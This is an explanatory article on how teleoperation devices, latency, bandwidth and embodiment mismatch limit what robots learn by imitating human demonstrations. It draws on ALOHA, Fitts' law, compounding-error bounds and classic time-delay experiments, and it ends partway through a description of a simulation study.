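# How teleoperation limits what robots learn from human demonstration

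## How a robot demonstration is made by teleoperation

In teleoperation, a person called the operator controls a robot in real time through a device such as a joystick, a virtual-reality headset or a second robot arm. Engineers first wanted teleoperation for places too dangerous for human hands, and by 1953 Central Research Laboratories was building linked arms for handling hazardous material. Laboratories and companies now also use it to record operators steering robots through ordinary jobs, such as folding a towel or fitting a battery. Each recording, called a demonstration, covers one performance of a task and contains the robot's sensor readings and the commands it received at each moment. From a set of demonstrations, a computer can learn a policy, which is a program that turns sensor readings into actions. The robot can then do the job without an operator.

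*How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains why researchers use teleoperation. Language models could learn from the text of the internet, but no comparable stock of robot data exists. Teleoperated recordings also match what the robot can physically do, because the robot itself made the movements. But Potter calls the method clunky. The operator works through a device that is usually slower and less sensitive than bare hands, and the policy copies the movements made through it.

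### One peg, from the hand to the robot and back

In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested ALOHA, a two-armed teleoperation rig they built for under $20,000. In one of the tasks, a robot arm picks up a peg, the other arm picks up a socket, and the two push them together in mid-air with about 5 mm of clearance. The researchers ran this task in simulation, with real control arms driving a simulated robot. Signals on the physical rig follow the same route, from the control arms to the robot.

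When the operator decides to shift a peg a little to the left, the rig doesn't measure that decision. It measures the joints of two small "leader" arms, which the operator holds and moves. Fifty times a second, a computer reads six joint angles and a gripper opening from each leader and sends these fourteen numbers to two larger "follower" arms as target positions. A controller inside each follower motor compares the target with the actual angle and drives the motor to reduce the difference.

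The gap turns out to carry information. Suppose the peg catches on the rim of the socket. The follower stops, the operator's hand carries the leader on a little further, and the motor pushes harder because its target has moved away. The force of the push is implicit in the difference between the leader's position and the follower's. Zhao and colleagues therefore store the leader's joint positions as the robot's actions. Had they stored the follower's positions instead, the recording would show an arm resting against a socket, with the push missing. (*U-ARM* (2025), which presents another low-cost control arm, describes the usual arrangement as one where the device only controls and all the training data comes from the robot. ALOHA is at least a partial exception.)

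The operator then has to see what the robot has done. For the simulated peg, operators watched a monitor. On other rigs, they stand in the room and look directly at the robot, or they wear a headset. In *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark for household humanoids, the headset shows a stereo view from the robot's head, while the policy gets a different image, only 84 by 84 pixels, from its own camera. When operators see that the peg has gone too far, they correct it, and the loop begins again.

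*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), in which the Maniformer team draws on more than 200,000 hours of collection, gives a simple formula for the delay around this loop:

$$T_{\text{total}} = T_{\text{ctrl}} + T_{\text{proc}} + \max_{i} T_i + T_{\text{video}}$$

Here $T_{\text{ctrl}}$ is the time the command takes to travel, $T_{\text{proc}}$ the delay from processing it, $T_i$ the time that body part $i$ takes to respond, and $T_{\text{video}}$ the time the picture takes to return. The formula uses the largest $T_i$ because it assumes that all the parts a task needs start moving together, so the total delay depends on the slowest one. In the team's experience that is most often the gripper, the waist or the wheeled base, in which case a faster arm would do little to reduce the delay. The team also found smoothing filters that took less than 0.01 ms to compute but made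 the robot's motion lag the operator's by more than 200 ms at some frequencies of movement.

### From the recording to a policy

Fifty times a second, ALOHA stores an observation paired with an action. The observation consists of the follower's joint positions and images from four cameras, two of them on the robot's wrists. The action is the fourteen numbers from the leaders. On the physical robot, a demonstration lasts 8 to 14 seconds and yields 400 to 700 such pairs. Zhao and colleagues collected 50 demonstrations for most tasks, which took 30 to 60 minutes per task, including resets and operator mistakes. Rigs for humanoids record similar data. *LocoManiLab* (2026) lists controller commands, measured robot states and images from the robot's own viewpoint. The operator's gaze and sense of touch are not normally recorded, though *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues,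 2026), a survey of robot data, describes one collection that also stores where the operator was looking on the camera display.

Imitation learning means training a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the computer gives the policy an observation from the recording, takes the policy's prediction of the next action, compares it with what the operator did, and adjusts the policy to shrink the difference. Written for a policy $\pi$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, training looks for

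$$\min_\theta \; -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+k} \mid s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the observation at time $t$, $a_{t:t+k}$ is the run of the operator's next $k$ actions, and the sum covers every moment in the demonstrations. A lower sum means that the policy gives the operator's actual movements a higher probability. No term in it depends on whether the peg went in, or on how long that took. If the operator hesitated for a second in front of the socket, hesitating is the correct answer. This is the basic reason to expect a ceiling, meaning a best performance that a policy can reach by copying demonstrations made through a given interface.

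The run of $k$ actions is called an action chunk. A policy that predicts one action at a time has to make 500 predictions in a ten-second task. Each small error moves the arm slightly away from the paths in the demonstrations, and the next prediction is then likely to be worse. Zhao and colleagues had the policy predict $k$ target positions at a time, and the robot carried them all out before taking a new observation. Averaged over two simulated tasks, each tested with human and with computer-scripted demonstrations, the success rate rose from 1% at $k=1$ to 44% at $k=100$, which is two seconds of motion. It fell slightly at $k=200$ and $k=400$, where the robot takes very few new observations during a task.

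Chunks also help with the operators' pauses. The image doesn't change during a pause, so a one-step policy has no cue for when to start moving again, and the team saw robots stall indefinitely. A chunk that spans the pause includes the movement that follows it. Inserting the peg remained difficult, however. The finished policy succeeded in 20% of trials after training on human demonstrations and 32% after training on scripted ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the variability of human movement.

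Much larger policies use the same method. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. One widely used example is π0.5. According to *Finetuning VLAs for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), it joins a 3-billion-parameter vision and language model to a smaller network for actions, and predicts chunks of 32 steps. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a VLA with 552 billion parameters that predicts 16-step chunks on one standard benchmark.

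Both models use flow matching to produce a chunk. During training, the computer blends a demonstrated chunk $A$ with random noise $\epsilon$, and the network learns the direction $A - \epsilon$ from the noise to the demonstration. At run time, the network starts from fresh noise and follows the learned direction, in four steps for ScaleVLA. Even at the new scale, $A$ is still a stretch of demonstrated motion. Where the demonstrations came from teleoperation, the same operators used the same device to produce the training targets for the largest and smallest models.

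### The devices and what each passes on

In a leader-follower system, the two arms have the same arrangement of joints, so each joint angle on the leader goes straight to its counterpart on the follower. ALOHA uses a commercial arm as the leader. Wu, Shentu and colleagues (2023) designed *GELLO* for three common robot arms. Its leader is a half-size 3D-printed copy of the follower and costs less than $300. The operator feels the copy resist when a joint nears the end of its range, and so learns something about the robot's limits without looking. The operator doesn't feel the robot's contact forces, because GELLO's motors are too weak to reproduce them, although *Improving Low-Cost Teleoperation* (2025) has since added force feedback to the design. Zhao and colleagues count the leader arm's weight as an advantage because it damps small tremors and keeps the operator from moving too fast, but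 it also limits the speed of everything the operator demonstrates.

Headsets with hand controllers usually transmit the position and orientation of each hand. Software must then find joint angles that put the robot's gripper in the corresponding place, a calculation called inverse kinematics. This calculation can fail near a singularity, a posture such as a fully straight elbow in which the arm cannot move in some direction. *UniBiDex* (2026) reports that mismatches of this kind produce unintended commands and failed demonstrations. Designers also choose between an absolute and a relative mapping. Under an absolute mapping, each hand position always corresponds to the same robot position, which keeps motion continuous but confines the robot to a scaled version of the operator's reach. Under a relative mapping, the robot follows only changes in hand position, so the operator can disengage,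 move the hand back and re-engage, as one lifts a computer mouse at the edge of a desk. *Maniformer* notes that each disengagement leaves a pause in the recording.

The SpaceMouse is a knob that a person can push along three axes and twist about each of them. In *Static Is Not Enough*, Zhou (2026) names the SpaceMouse and headset controllers as the two dominant devices for collecting demonstrations. Operators typically use the SpaceMouse to set the gripper's velocity, so pushing harder moves the gripper faster and letting go stops it. In *A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces* (2026), operators opened and closed the gripper with separate keyboard keys. The SpaceMouse costs about $150 and is better suited to small, fine adjustments than to long sweeps across a table.

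Gloves and exoskeletons also record the movement of the fingers, or of the joints of the whole arm. *Labimus* (2026), a simulated chemistry laboratory, pairs a glove that measures finger angles with leader arms built like the humanoid's own. The operator's hand rarely matches the robot's exactly. Dengxiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *XRoboToolKit-T*, track 26 joints of the operator's hand without a glove and translate them for robot hands that may have only six motors. They also doubt that force-feedback gloves solve the problem of touch, since the feedback may come too late for the operator to correct a failing grip. Exoskeletons can return contact forces to the arm, but they add weight and calibration work.

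### Latency, bandwidth and embodiment mismatch

Latency, $T_{\text{total}}$ in the formula above, is the time from an operator's command to the moment the operator sees the robot's response. Teleoperators overshoot when they add to a command before seeing its effect, as people do when they keep turning a shower tap before the hot water arrives. To avoid this, they learn to move a little and wait.

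Bandwidth is how much information the operator and robot can exchange per second, including how many joints the operator can command at once. A fairground claw machine, with one stick and one button, has very little. The humanoid in *BiGym 2.0* has more, but not enough for a whole body. The operator steers the arms with their hands, and the base and its height with two thumbsticks. On some tasks, the operator has to click a stick to switch into a separate mode for bending the torso, whereas a person bends and reaches in one movement without thinking.

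Embodiment mismatch is the difference between the human body and the robot in shape, reach, joints, strength and touch. A person picking up a coin with kitchen tongs faces a similar mismatch. But some robots can also move in ways people can't, such as turning a wrist continuously in one direction.

### Three ways to hit a ceiling

Van Haastregt, Orthmann and colleagues (2026) write in *Hybrid Imitation Learning* that "what an operator can demonstrate bounds what imitation learning can learn." This claim covers at least three situations, which call for different remedies.

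Operators cannot demonstrate some tasks at all. Zhao and colleagues used ALOHA to try to recreate 15 tasks from videos of a rig that cost over ten times as much. ALOHA managed 14, but it could not roll a pair of balls around in the palm because it has grippers instead of a hand. Its motors are also too weak to twist open a sealed bottle of water. A better interface would not remove these limits, because they come from the robot. In other cases, the interface keeps a skill out of the data. Van Haastregt and colleagues point out that a robot can easily turn a wrist joint through several full revolutions, but an operator whose own hand guides the robot struggles to demonstrate this. A joint with no human counterpart is even harder to demonstrate.

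Operators can demonstrate other tasks, but only slowly or clumsily. Zhao and colleagues asked six people to thread a cable tie with ALOHA, both at the usual 50 commands a second and at 5. They took 20 seconds on average at the higher rate and 33 at the lower. Operators may also slow down on purpose, as they did in *Learning Bimanual Manipulation via Action Chunking and Inter-Arm Coordination with Transformers* (2025) to get more precise recordings. Wu and colleagues timed their participants doing each task with bare hands and treated the result as the lower bound for teleoperation. But a robot may be slower or faster than a hand, and a policy can improve on a demonstration only as far as the robot's own abilities allow.

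The last kind of limit arises when the operator acts on information that the recording does not contain. It is easy to miss because the demonstration can look perfect. In a Maniformer experiment, operators had the robot pick up a block, placed outside its initial view, with the nearer arm. Operators standing in the room could see the block and reached straight for it. The policy trained on those recordings picked the correct arm in 50% of trials, which is chance. Limiting operators to the robot's view hardly helped (53%) if they already knew where the block was. When operators first made the robot lean over and look, the trained policy chose the correct arm in all 30 trials, though it completed the whole pick-and-place in only 60%. More recordings of the direct reach would not have helped, because they would also have lacked the block's location. Van Haastregt and colleagues had a similar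 problem with a screw cap. A closed cap and a cap turned once look nearly identical to the camera, and their ordinary policy tended to turn the cap once or twice and then pull while it was still threaded.

A trained policy is an imperfect copy of many demonstrations, so it may not inherit all of their flaws: the gaps left by what operators could not show, the time they wasted, and the choices they made using information only they had. Engineers can also improve the device, give the operator an automatic helper, or let the robot practise by trial and error after the demonstrations end. Experiments are needed to determine which of the interface's limits affect the trained robot, and which of those these measures can remove.

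## What theory says about the limit an interface sets

Researchers can predict part of the limit an interface sets before anyone trains a robot. They can use Fitts's law, a model of human movement from the 1950s, to estimate how long an operator needs to reach a target through a given device. They can also use the set of actions the device can transmit to work out what a policy can gain by copying that operator.

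### Fitts' law

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a rule for how long people take to reach a target. The time depends on the target's distance relative to its width, so people can hit a large, distant target as quickly as a small, near one. Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Fitts' Law to Benchmark Assisted Human-Robot Performance*, write the law as

$$\text{ID} = \log_2\left(\frac{D}{W} + 1\right), \qquad \text{MT} = a + b \cdot \text{ID}$$

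where $D$ is the distance to the target, $W$ its width, ID the index of difficulty in bits, and MT the movement time. The slope $b$ is the time each extra bit costs, and the intercept $a$ is a fixed time that every reach takes.

A 30 cm reach to a target 2 cm wide has a difficulty of 4 bits, because the ratio of distance to width is 15, adding one makes 16, and 16 is 2 to the fourth power. Throughput is the number of bits a person completes per second. Leaving the intercept aside, an operator with a throughput of 4 bits per second makes this reach in 1 second, and an operator with 1 bit per second needs 4 seconds. Halving the target's width to 1 cm adds almost one bit, which adds about a quarter of a second for the faster operator and about a second for the slower one.

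The logarithm makes sense if a reach is a series of corrections. If each correction halves the remaining error, a target twice as far away needs only one more correction. *The Use of Virtual Fixtures as Perceptual Overlays to Enhance Operator Performance* (Rosenberg, 1992) gives the example of threading a needle, which is slow because it takes many fine adjustments and there is a limit to how fast people can see and correct errors. *A Kinematic Information-Theoretic Transmission Scheme for Goal-Directed Movements* (Gori and Rioul, 2018) reports a similar pattern in recorded movements. Over many repetitions of the same reach, the spread of positions grows while the hand covers the distance, then shrinks towards zero. At best it shrinks exponentially, which corresponds to a constant number of bits per second.

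No theory predicts $a$ and $b$, as Gori and Rioul point out, so experimenters have to fit them to measured reaches. Researchers also disagree about how to compute throughput, which makes comparisons between studies rough. Some take $1/b$, which ignores the intercept $a$, while others divide the average difficulty by the average time.

The law can also separate two of the interface's faults. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Fitts' Law for speed-accuracy trade-off describes a diversity-enabled sweet spot*, model a reach as a control loop with a delay $T$ that can carry $R$ bits per unit of time. They prove that the worst-case time for reaches of up to distance $D$ is at least

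$$T + \frac{1}{R}\log_2\left(\frac{2D}{W}\right)$$

The logarithm here is Fitts' original version of the index of difficulty. Latency adds the same amount of time to an easy reach and a hard one, while the time added by low bandwidth grows with the difficulty. The team then had people move a cursor with a steering wheel and inserted delay, coarser signals or both between the wheel and the cursor. Reaching times behaved as the formula predicts. But the formula counts the delay once per reach, and operators who move a little, wait to see the result and move again face it at every correction, so latency can slow them by more than this minimum.

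### Throughput in real teleoperation

Pan and colleagues had 24 people steer a robot arm around a ring of targets using a small desktop handle, while they watched a rendering of the arm on a screen. When the operators had no automatic help, the fitted line was $\text{MT} = -0.28 + 0.54 \cdot \text{ID}$, or about 1.9 bits per second taken as $1/b$. On that line, the 4-bit reach takes 1.9 seconds. (The negative intercept has no physical meaning. The line describes only the difficulties tested, from 2.8 to 4.6 bits.)

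Buttons are far slower. Factory workers program industrial arms with a teach pendant, a handheld box with a plus and a minus button for each degree of freedom (each independent way the tool can move). Lin and Lin (2014), in *A Novel Teaching System for Industrial Robots*, measured about 0.5 bits per second with a pendant, and by their fitted line the 4-bit reach would take 9 seconds. They also tested a pen that cameras tracked and the robot followed. Users reached about 9 bits per second with the pen, at which rate the same reach would take half a second. However, they touched targets on their own bench while the robot moved at another, so the figure is close to what a hand can do with any pen. It is better evidence of how much the pendant slows people down than of how fast teleoperation can be.

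Surgical tools show a gap of similar size. *The Investigation of Laparoscopic Instrument Movement Control and Learning Effect* compares published throughputs for keyhole surgery. People who used an instrument as an ordinary long tool in plain view reached 8.43 bits per second, while those who used electronic cursor devices designed for a powered instrument reached 0.91 to 1.39. For ordinary computer devices, *Let Us Dance Just a Little Bit More* (Roos, Oulasvirta and colleagues, 2011) cites about 4 bits per second for a mouse and 2 for a joystick.

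A device's throughput can depend on what its signals control. In *Comparing Alternate Modes of Teleoperation for Constrained Tasks* (2019), Mower, Merkt and colleagues had 21 people use a gamepad to point a seven-joint arm at targets on a large screen. Throughput was generally highest when the sticks moved only the point on the screen and software worked out the joint angles, and lower when each stick axis drove a joint. Having fewer things to control made operators faster, at least on a task that needed only two dimensions.

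Fitts' law also describes people less reliably when they work through a poor machine. In *Master-Slave Manipulator Performance for Various Dynamic Characteristics and Positioning Task Parameters*, operators generally showed one rate for travelling to the target and another for the fine positioning at the end. The two rates matched, as the law requires, only when a well-trained operator used the manipulator with the best dynamics.

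*Humanoid Factors* (2026) notes that robots' movement times need not increase with Fitts' index of difficulty, because their controllers lack the limits of human nerves and muscles. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, for example, the arm was set to cover 12 cm in 0.6 seconds when it moved by itself, whether the target was 2 cm or 1 cm wide. The fitted line for unaided operators gives 1.2 and 1.7 seconds for those two reaches. The robot had the advantage of knowing every target's exact position from the start, but the comparison still shows that the arm's motors were not what made the operators slow.

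### What a pointing test leaves out

Roos and colleagues argue that Fitts' law seriously understates what the human body can do. A pointing test measures how one body part, or a few, move to targets that an experimenter chose. It doesn't measure the ability to move many parts at once, or skilled movement that isn't aimed at a target, as in dance.

Their alternative is to ask how exactly a person can repeat a complicated movement. They recorded a professional dancer with 37 markers at 120 frames a second, and had her perform each sequence twice. For each component of the motion, they removed whatever the previous two frames already predicted, then measured the correlation $\rho$ between what was left in the two performances. Apart from a small correction, the throughput of one component is

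$$-\frac{F}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2)$$

where $F$ is the frame rate. A correlation of 0.9 at 120 frames a second gives 144 bits per second, and the team added up the components. The totals ran from 640 to 1,653 bits per second, hundreds of times the figure for a mouse.

That ratio shouldn't be taken literally. The data come from a single dancer, and the two scales measure different things. Software aligned the two performances in time before the comparison, which removed timing errors. The formula treats the unpredicted part of each frame as independent of the next frame's, but bodies move smoothly, so the method may count some information more than once.

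A teleoperation interface can score well in a pointing test and still lose much of the operator's movement. It may transmit the hand's position almost perfectly but not the movements of the fingers and elbow or the lean of the torso. The operator then has to do in sequence what the body would have done at once, and a test with a single pointer can't detect the difference.

### The restricted action set

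*When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of loss formally. In a state $s$, the robot can take any action in a set $A$, but the interface lets the operator choose only from a smaller set $A^e(s)$ within it. Some interfaces, such as a joystick that drives one axis at a time, limit the directions of movement. Others limit speed. In two of the paper's simulated tasks, the demonstrator could use commands only up to a tenth of the robot's maximum.

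Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average, with more reward for finishing sooner. Let $\Pi$ be all the policies that choose from $A$, and $\Pi^e$ those that always stay within $A^e(s)$. Every policy in $\Pi^e$ is also in $\Pi$, so

$$J(\pi_{\text{operator}}) \;\le\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi^e} J(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi)$$

Removing actions can't raise the best achievable performance, and it may not lower it. For example, a one-axis joystick is enough to press a button straight ahead. The right-hand inequality is strict only when every best policy needs an action that the interface removes.

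Behaviour cloning falls towards the left of this chain, because every recorded action lies in $A^e(s)$. With unlimited data and perfect training, it reproduces the operator's own behaviour. More demonstrations through the same joystick make the copy more accurate but don't change the behaviour being copied. Li and colleagues assume a skilled operator who already does the best that the restricted set allows, so the first two quantities are equal. With a beginner, training the operator better could still raise the score without changing the device.

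The same argument applies to latency. Operators who see the scene half a second late can only follow policies that react to an old state, and the best of those can't beat the best policy that reacts to the current one. The argument doesn't cover cases where the operator has information the policy lacks, as when Maniformer operators could see the block from across the room. The learned policy then performs worse than even the operator, and the inequality doesn't show by how much.

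### A joystick that moves one axis at a time

Suppose a gripper has to move 0.3 m to the right, 0.3 m forward and 0.3 m up. With a joystick that drives one axis at a time, the operator makes three separate movements and the gripper travels 0.9 m. The straight line is

$$\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.52 \text{ m}$$

so the joystick makes the path about 1.7 times as long. If the gripper always moves at 0.1 m per second, the difference is 9 seconds against 5.2. If the limit of 0.1 m per second applies to each axis separately, the three axes can run together and the direct movement takes 3 seconds. Switching axes comes on top. At one second per switch, two switches bring the operator's total to 11 seconds.

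Aiming adds more time. If each leg has to end within a 2 cm window, the operator makes the 4-bit reach from the earlier example three times, for a total of 12 bits. Under Fitts' law, a single reach of 52 cm requires only about 4.8 bits. At a joystick's 2 bits per second, the three legs take 6 seconds and the single reach takes 2.4. The 2.4-second estimate is somewhat too low, because the basic law includes only the distance along the line of travel, while a free reach must also end in the right place sideways and vertically. *Metrics for 3D Object Pointing and Manipulation in Virtual Reality* (2021) extends the law to full three-dimensional movement, using simulated teleoperation tasks.

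A policy that copies these demonstrations perfectly also travels 0.9 m and makes the same stops. The robot could have taken the diagonal, but no operator commanded that path.

### Errors that build up

A real copy is imperfect, and its errors can cost more than they first appear to. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved the standard result in 2010. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, and in the situations that occur in the demonstrations the policy makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. Until its first mistake, the policy stays on the operator's path. After it, the robot may be somewhere that no demonstration covers, and in the worst case it does everything wrong until the end. A first mistake at step $t$ can therefore spoil all the $T - t + 1$ steps from there on. Adding this up over all the possible moments for the first mistake gives an expected loss of at most

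$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

The loss can grow with the square of the task's length. A ten-second task with 50 commands a second has $T = 500$ steps. If the robot makes one mistake per thousand steps, the expected number of spoiled steps could be as high as 125. If it recovered immediately from every mistake, the expected number would be 0.5.

This means a slow interface can make the policy less successful as well as slower. A demonstration that takes 1.7 times as long, as the joystick's path would at constant speed, has 1.7 times as many steps, which roughly triples the worst-case loss. The calculation assumes the same error rate at both lengths, so it may overstate the harm if slow movements are easier to predict.

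The bound describes the worst case. A gripper that drifts 2 mm off course can often recover, particularly if some demonstrations show an operator correcting the same kind of error. Predicting actions in chunks also helps, because the robot makes fewer decisions. Even with perfect recovery, though, the robot would only match the operator's performance.

### When a copy can beat the people it copies

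For plain copying, the limit holds even with many demonstrators. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) consider a model that learns from $k$ experts with unlimited data. The model learns the average of the experts' action probabilities. If it acts with those probabilities, its expected reward is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best expert's.

A model can outperform the experts it learned from if it always chooses the action it considers most likely, rather than choosing each action as often as the experts did. Imagine an expert who picks the right move 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random. The right move is still the most common, so a model that always takes the most common move is always right. Zhang and colleagues prove that this works for an expert with random errors. They also tested it on chess, training models on games by players rated no higher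 than 1000, 1300 or 1500. When the models nearly always played their most likely move, the first two reached a rating of around 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. The third did not surpass its players. The team attributes this to less variety in those players' moves, which left fewer individual blunders for the model to average out.

Some of an operator's faults resemble those blunders. A tremor goes left in one demonstration and right in another, and an overshoot happens only sometimes, so a policy trained on many recordings may well move more smoothly than any of its operators. The joystick's restriction is different because every demonstration shares it. The diagonal movement has a probability of zero in all of them, so choosing the most likely action can't recover it. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found the same dependence on independent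 errors in a language model trained on statements by simulated experts. Each expert had only 20% of the facts right, but with 100 experts whose errors were independent, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. The team warns that real non-experts often share misconceptions, in which case a majority vote may not help. An interface that all the operators use has the same effect.

The proofs assume a finite list of options and one decision at a time, so they apply only loosely to robots. A robot's commands are continuous, and each one changes the situation for the next. With continuous commands, a policy can also output an average command that no operator gave. Suppose a third of the operators start by moving right, a third forward and a third up. A policy that outputs the average moves along the diagonal, but at only a third of full speed on each axis, so the trip would still take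 9 seconds. It also soon enters a region that no demonstration covers. If some operators pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the average goes straight into it. A policy can therefore easily take actions that no operator took, but these often don't help. In a simulated maze, Li and colleagues' plain copying policy took 69% of its actions from outside the demonstrator's range and reached the goal in 12% of trials.

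A policy can also gain by combining the good parts of different demonstrations. If one operator grasps quickly but inserts badly, and another does the reverse, a policy that copied each at the right stage would beat both. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for experts who are each reliable on part of a problem and random elsewhere. If the weaker expert's errors aren't random, something else must lead the policy to copy the better one. Abreu and colleagues show that, with two experts, the one who is better on a question must tend to supply more of the data on it. That often happens in writing, since lawyers write more about law than other people do. It is less likely in robot data if every operator records the whole task, so engineers may have to select the good segments. Mixing devices could help too. If one interface allows long sweeps and another allows fine twists, the limit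 is the performance of the best policy that uses both sets of actions, which may be well above the limit for either device.

The argument is much weaker when the robot learns only the goal from the demonstrations and works out the actions itself. Moving along three axes in turn leaves the gripper in the same place as moving along the diagonal. A reward that depends only on the state therefore gives the operator's detour no advantage, and the robot can search the whole of $A$. Li and colleagues take this approach, with an algorithm that estimates how close each state is to the goal. The robot has to practise, including with actions that nobody has shown to be safe, and the task needs a recognisable end state, which fitting a battery has and stirring a sauce may not. The interface can still influence the result, because operators visit only the states along their own route. If the robot treats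 every unfamiliar state as a sign of no progress, it will avoid the diagonal even though it could take it.

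## Experiments on delay between operator and robot

The time that delay adds to a task depends on how often the operator stops to see what the robot has done. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, studied this with a manipulator that could move in two directions and close its jaws. Operators used it to grasp a small block, with no delay and with delays of 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, tested simple and complex tasks.

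Most of Ferrell's operators settled without instruction on a strategy called move-and-wait, in which the operator makes a movement, holds still for the full delay until the picture is up to date, and then makes the next movement. Continuous correction works badly with a three-second delay because the operator reacts to where the robot was three seconds ago and keeps pushing after it has passed the target.

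Regular waits make completion time predictable. Farajiparvar, Ying and Pandya (2020), in *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation*, give the relation as

$$t(I) = t_r + \sum_{i=1}^{N(I)} (t_{mi} + t_{wi}) + (t_r + t_d)\,N(I) + t_g + t_d$$

where $I$ is the difficulty of the task, $N(I)$ the number of movements, $t_r$ the operator's reaction time, $t_{mi}$ the duration of movement $i$, $t_{wi}$ the waiting time after it, $t_g$ the time to grasp, and $t_d$ the delay. (The term $t_d N(I)$ already includes one delay per movement, so $t_{wi}$ can only mean extra waiting.) The delay appears $N(I) + 1$ times, once for each movement and once for the grasp. If a job needs four movements, every extra second of delay adds five seconds.

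Ferrell could therefore predict how long a task would take with delay by counting the movements needed in trials without delay. The number of movements grew in proportion to an index of difficulty like the one in Fitts' law, so delay added the most time to precise work.

### A full arm with a 3.5-second delay

Ferrell's manipulator was much simpler than a robot arm. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test at MIT with an arm that had six degrees of freedom. The work was meant for space, where a signal to the Moon and back through a relay satellite takes five to six seconds. Black delayed the camera's picture by 3.5 seconds by recording it on one videotape machine and running the tape to a second machine that played it back.

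Three students practised for four and a half hours each and then completed 360 trials between them. They stacked two blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and fitted a plate with a hole in it over a peg. Each task had an easier and a harder size. The students saw the scene only on a monitor and felt no contact forces. All of them adopted move-and-wait without being told about it, and their average completion times rose almost linearly with the number of waits, by slightly more than 3.5 seconds per wait.

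Suppose that a job takes 6 seconds without delay and requires 15 waits with it. If each wait costs 3.7 seconds, which is the delay plus 0.2 seconds for the operator to react, the job takes

$$6 + 15 \times 3.7 = 61.5 \text{ seconds}$$

This is about ten times as long. The ratio was similar in Black's experiment, falling within 10% of ten for four of the six combinations of task and size. The ratio depends on the delay. With the same 15 waits and a one-second delay, the job would take 24 seconds.

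Black also timed grasping, carrying and final positioning separately. Positioning took a larger share of the total time when there was a delay. In the plate task, reducing the hole around the 13 mm peg from 25 mm to 16 mm significantly increased positioning time with delay, but made no clear difference without it.

Besides adding waiting time, the delay made depth harder to judge. A single camera shows depth poorly, and without delay the students learned to wobble the jaws quickly around the target until the alignment looked right. They couldn't do this when the picture came 3.5 seconds late, and they often lowered the peg in front of the hole or behind it. They also found it hard to hold still, since even breathing moved the control arm, and Black recommended a brake to lock it during waits. Sometimes a student pressed the robot's jaws against the table, which kept the jaws from moving sideways,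 and went through several cycles of moving and waiting before noticing.

### Delays of less than a second

Most operators who collect robot data work much closer to the robot, and their delays are usually tens or hundreds of milliseconds. The delay at which people start to wait varies between experiments. In *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability* (Ichihara and Miura, 2025), students sewed virtual tissue with delays of up to 300 ms, and many used move-and-wait at 200 and 300 ms. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, operators guided a robot arm through a series of gates and began to pause only when more than 1.5 seconds of delay was added to the existing video delay of 250 to 500 ms. The tasks may explain some of the difference, because a stitch has to enter at a marked point, while a path through gates allows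 more continuous movement.

In the gate experiment, operators slowed down and kept their accuracy when they could take as long as they needed. When the experimenters set a pace of 90 seconds per lap, errors continued to grow with the delay, and some operators didn't finish in time.

Practice helps operators work with longer delays. In *Telesurgery of Microscopic Micromanipulator System “NeuRobot” in Neurosurgery*, operators with a 700 ms delay averaged 157 seconds in their first session and 107 in their third. Practised operators without added delay took about 62 seconds, so practice removed about half of the time the delay added. The operators may have become better at planning around the delay without getting used to it. *High-Level Teleoperation System for Aerial Exploration of Indoor Environments* cites a finding by Held and colleagues that people essentially cannot adapt their movements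 to delays as short as 0.3 seconds.

### Where the delay comes from

On a rig inside one building, the network may cause only a small part of the delay. The Maniformer team's formula in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* adds the times for the command, processing, the slowest body part and the video. If, for example, the command takes 10 ms, processing 60 ms, the gripper 250 ms and the video 80 ms, the total is 400 ms. Making the arm twice as fast would not reduce this total, because the gripper is the slowest part.

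Processing delay is easy to underestimate because it includes more than the time a computer spends calculating. The team's smoothing filters could compute almost instantly and still make the robot lag. A simple filter, for example, could remove tremor by replacing each hand position with the average of the latest 21 positions. Adding 21 numbers takes almost no time, but if the hand is moving steadily, their average is the position from ten readings ago. At 50 readings a second, that is a delay of 200 ms, so a hand moving at 10 cm per second would be 2 cm ahead of the position the robot receives.

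Averaging fewer positions reduces the lag but lets more tremor through. Many other filters delay slow and fast movements by different amounts, so an engineer has to measure the delay by moving the input device and timing the robot's response.

Slow grippers add time even to simple tasks. The team found that each extra 100 ms of gripper delay adds about 200 ms to a pick-and-place, because the arm waits once while the gripper closes on the object and again while it lets go.

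### Adding delay in simulation

The Maniformer team measured how delay affects operators by having them move a simulated gripper to random positions and orientations as quickly as possible. The targets were 2, 4 and 8 cm in size, with 10 trials for each combination of target size and delay. The team added up to 800 ms of delay to the simulator's fixed latency of about 33 ms.

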